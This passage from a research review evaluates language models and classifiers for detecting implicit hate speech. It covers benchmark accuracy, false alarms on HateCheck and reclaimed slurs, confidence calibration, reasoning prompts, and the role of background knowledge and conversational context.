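| SBIC | 82.3% | 79.6% | 75.4% | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| LHd | 69.6% | 66.9% | 64.5% | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| State_ToxiCN | 74.7% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| ProsCons | 91.3% | 89.2% | 82.9% | 91.4 | 88.9 |

The framework had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 2.8 points, but the highest F1 on only two. Its accuracy on the Chinese datasets had a standard deviation of more than 4 points over three runs, so its leads there could be due to chance. The method for targeted comments also trains on the test comments, without their labels. A live platform can't train on comments that haven't been posted yet, so it would have to keep retraining the classifier or accept that results might be worse.

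There is better evidence that different types of comments need different methods. On targeted comments in LHd, accuracy was 81.2% with the method intended for them, 72.5% with the context-dependent method and 60.4% with the shallow method. But for shallow comments, the context-dependent method was more accurate than the shallow method on three of the four datasets. The shallow method's main benefit is speed. It takes about 0.04 seconds per comment, while the others take several seconds or more.

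Choosing categories more accurately would not remove most of the errors, since overall accuracy rose by at most 3 points when human annotators chose them. The framework wrongly flagged rough but enthusiastic praise for a video game player and missed an insinuation about how a woman had won a promotion. The comparison also leaves out recent prompted models, and a newer one might beat GPT-4 by more than the framework did.

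### Harmless sentences in HateCheck

HateCheck's non-hateful tests contain features that often occur in hate speech. Some mention a group neutrally, as in "My dentist is Muslim." Others quote hate speech to condemn it, as in "Whoever wrote 'refugees go home' on our wall should be ashamed." Still others contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, or insults aimed at individuals or at things that are not protected groups.

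The three small models that Melis and colleagues tested in 2025 wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. More recent models do better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four prompted models from Chinese companies in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. MiniMax still flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it (16%), and its explanations sometimes described the words as a quotation. Some of the improvement may come from models having seen HateCheck in training.

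Neutral mentions of a group no longer seem to be a major problem on this test. GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of its false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

All four models gave the same wrong answer on 26 cases. In 24 of these, they flagged abuse of an individual or of something other than a protected group as hate speech. The models were not told which definition of hate speech to use, so these errors reflect a difference in definitions more than a failure to understand the text.

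Wang and Song also compared hateful sentences that differed only in which of seven groups they named. Hy4 missed sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it described that version as personal or as not targeting a group, but described another version as an attack on a protected group. These explanations may not show what caused the decision, but they would mislead a moderator who relied on them.

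Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt did not significantly reduce the gap for either model, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when it was added. Developers who list protected groups in a prompt should check that the list is complete and test the prompt on each group.

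### Reclaimed slurs

HateCheck's examples of reclaimed slurs are constructed. In *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), members of the affected communities judged 300 posts, most of them from social media, with 100 for each of three slurs. They were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which is information a moderation system usually doesn't have. Like other ratings by targeted groups, the labels reflect a view that outsiders may not share.

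Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models (including GPT-4o and Llama 3), four moderation systems and Perspective. Agreement with the community's majority label ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed sense, and only two systems were more accurate than one that always answered "reclaimed" would be. Both needed definitions in the prompt to do so. WildGuard, a guard model designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Agreement was lowest for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

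Giving models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some of them but made Llama 3 worse. When the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, stated that reclaimed language was allowed, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which increased the risk of missing real attacks. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

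### Over-sensitivity and confidence

Older models often flagged harmless posts about sensitive subjects. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on three datasets of implicit hate. On Latent Hate, Mixtral's recall was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than its precision, depending on the prompt, because it flagged many harmless tweets. The harmless texts in Latent Hate and SBIC include news about attacks on minorities, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to this pairing of minority groups with sensitive topics. GPT-3.5 was more balanced but leaned slightly towards missing hate. The newer models in SoftHateBench also erred mainly by missing hate, so a developer can't assume that a prompted model will be over-sensitive.

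A platform could send uncertain decisions to human moderators, but this works only if wrong answers have lower confidence than correct ones. An AUC can measure this too, as the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. This AUC was 0.96 for GPT-3.5's token probabilities on ToxiGen, the easiest of the three datasets, but only 0.67 on Latent Hate. The confidence Mixtral stated in words distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance on any of the three.

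More recent models also vary. On HateCheck, Wang and Song measured an AUC of 0.925 for GLM's stated confidence and 0.778 for MiniMax's. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong answers, so people who reviewed only its less confident decisions would catch few of its mistakes.

### Does reasoning before the answer help?

Reasoning might help a model find a coded target or an unstated conclusion. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that it significantly improves results on datasets of subtle abuse. Experimental results are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation with the answer made Llama 2 less prone to false alarms, but none of their five kinds of prompt was best overall. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found that asking for reasoning had almost no effect on GPT-3.5's toxicity judgements.

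In SoftHateBench, gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before answering, flagged 48.9% of the basic arguments, while the smaller Gemma 3 flagged 73.5%. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that general reasoning is not enough. But gpt-oss also flagged fewer of the openly hateful posts, so it may have a higher threshold for calling any text hateful. Running the same model with and without reasoning, on both hostile and harmless arguments, would be a fairer test of whether reasoning helps.

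A model's reasoning may be useful even if it doesn't improve the answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) examines whether models reason longer about moderation decisions that people find hard. If they do, a platform could use the length of the reasoning to choose posts for human review.

### Background knowledge and conversation

Some implicit hate is impossible to recognise without outside knowledge. Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash write neutral background information about each tweet in Latent Hate, then gave it to a small trained classifier. This raised the classifier's macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. Information from ConceptNet, an existing database of everyday knowledge, raised it almost as much, to 0.74. Gemini scored 0.70 when it classified the tweets itself. The best way to add the background was to turn it and the tweet into separate vectors. Having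 Gemini rewrite the tweet to include the background lowered the classifier's score to 0.71.

Other posts require the conversation around them. Suppose two people each reply, "This is exactly what the town needed to hear":

| Post they are answering | What the reply does | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| "Refugees should be barred from the library." | Endorses the ban | Yes |
| "Barring refugees from the library would be a disgrace." | Condemns the ban | No |

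A detector that receives only the reply has the same input in both cases, so if it gives the same answer each time, it must get one right and the other wrong, at any threshold. If it also receives the earlier post, it can work out whether that post supports the ban and whether the reply agrees with it. A quotation within a single post requires a similar judgement, which is why the checklist by Girón and colleagues includes whether the writer endorses the message.

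For *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) collected 7,388 English and Danish replies with the posts they answered. Annotators labelled each reply for hate, constructive speech and agreement with the earlier post. The best trained classifier had an average F1 of 82.0% when given the earlier post and 81.6% without it. The gain may be small because most replies are clear on their own, so context could still matter for the others.

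Brook and Markov describe earlier work in which annotators labelled 18% of posts abusive without seeing the conversation, but only 10% when they could see it. Yet adding the conversation to a classifier's input made it less accurate. In other studies, conversational context raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. A detector may fail to use the relevant part of a long conversation, or be misled by hostile words in someone else's post. Researchers could test this directly by placing the same reply under two opposing posts and counting how often a detector labels it correctly in both cases.
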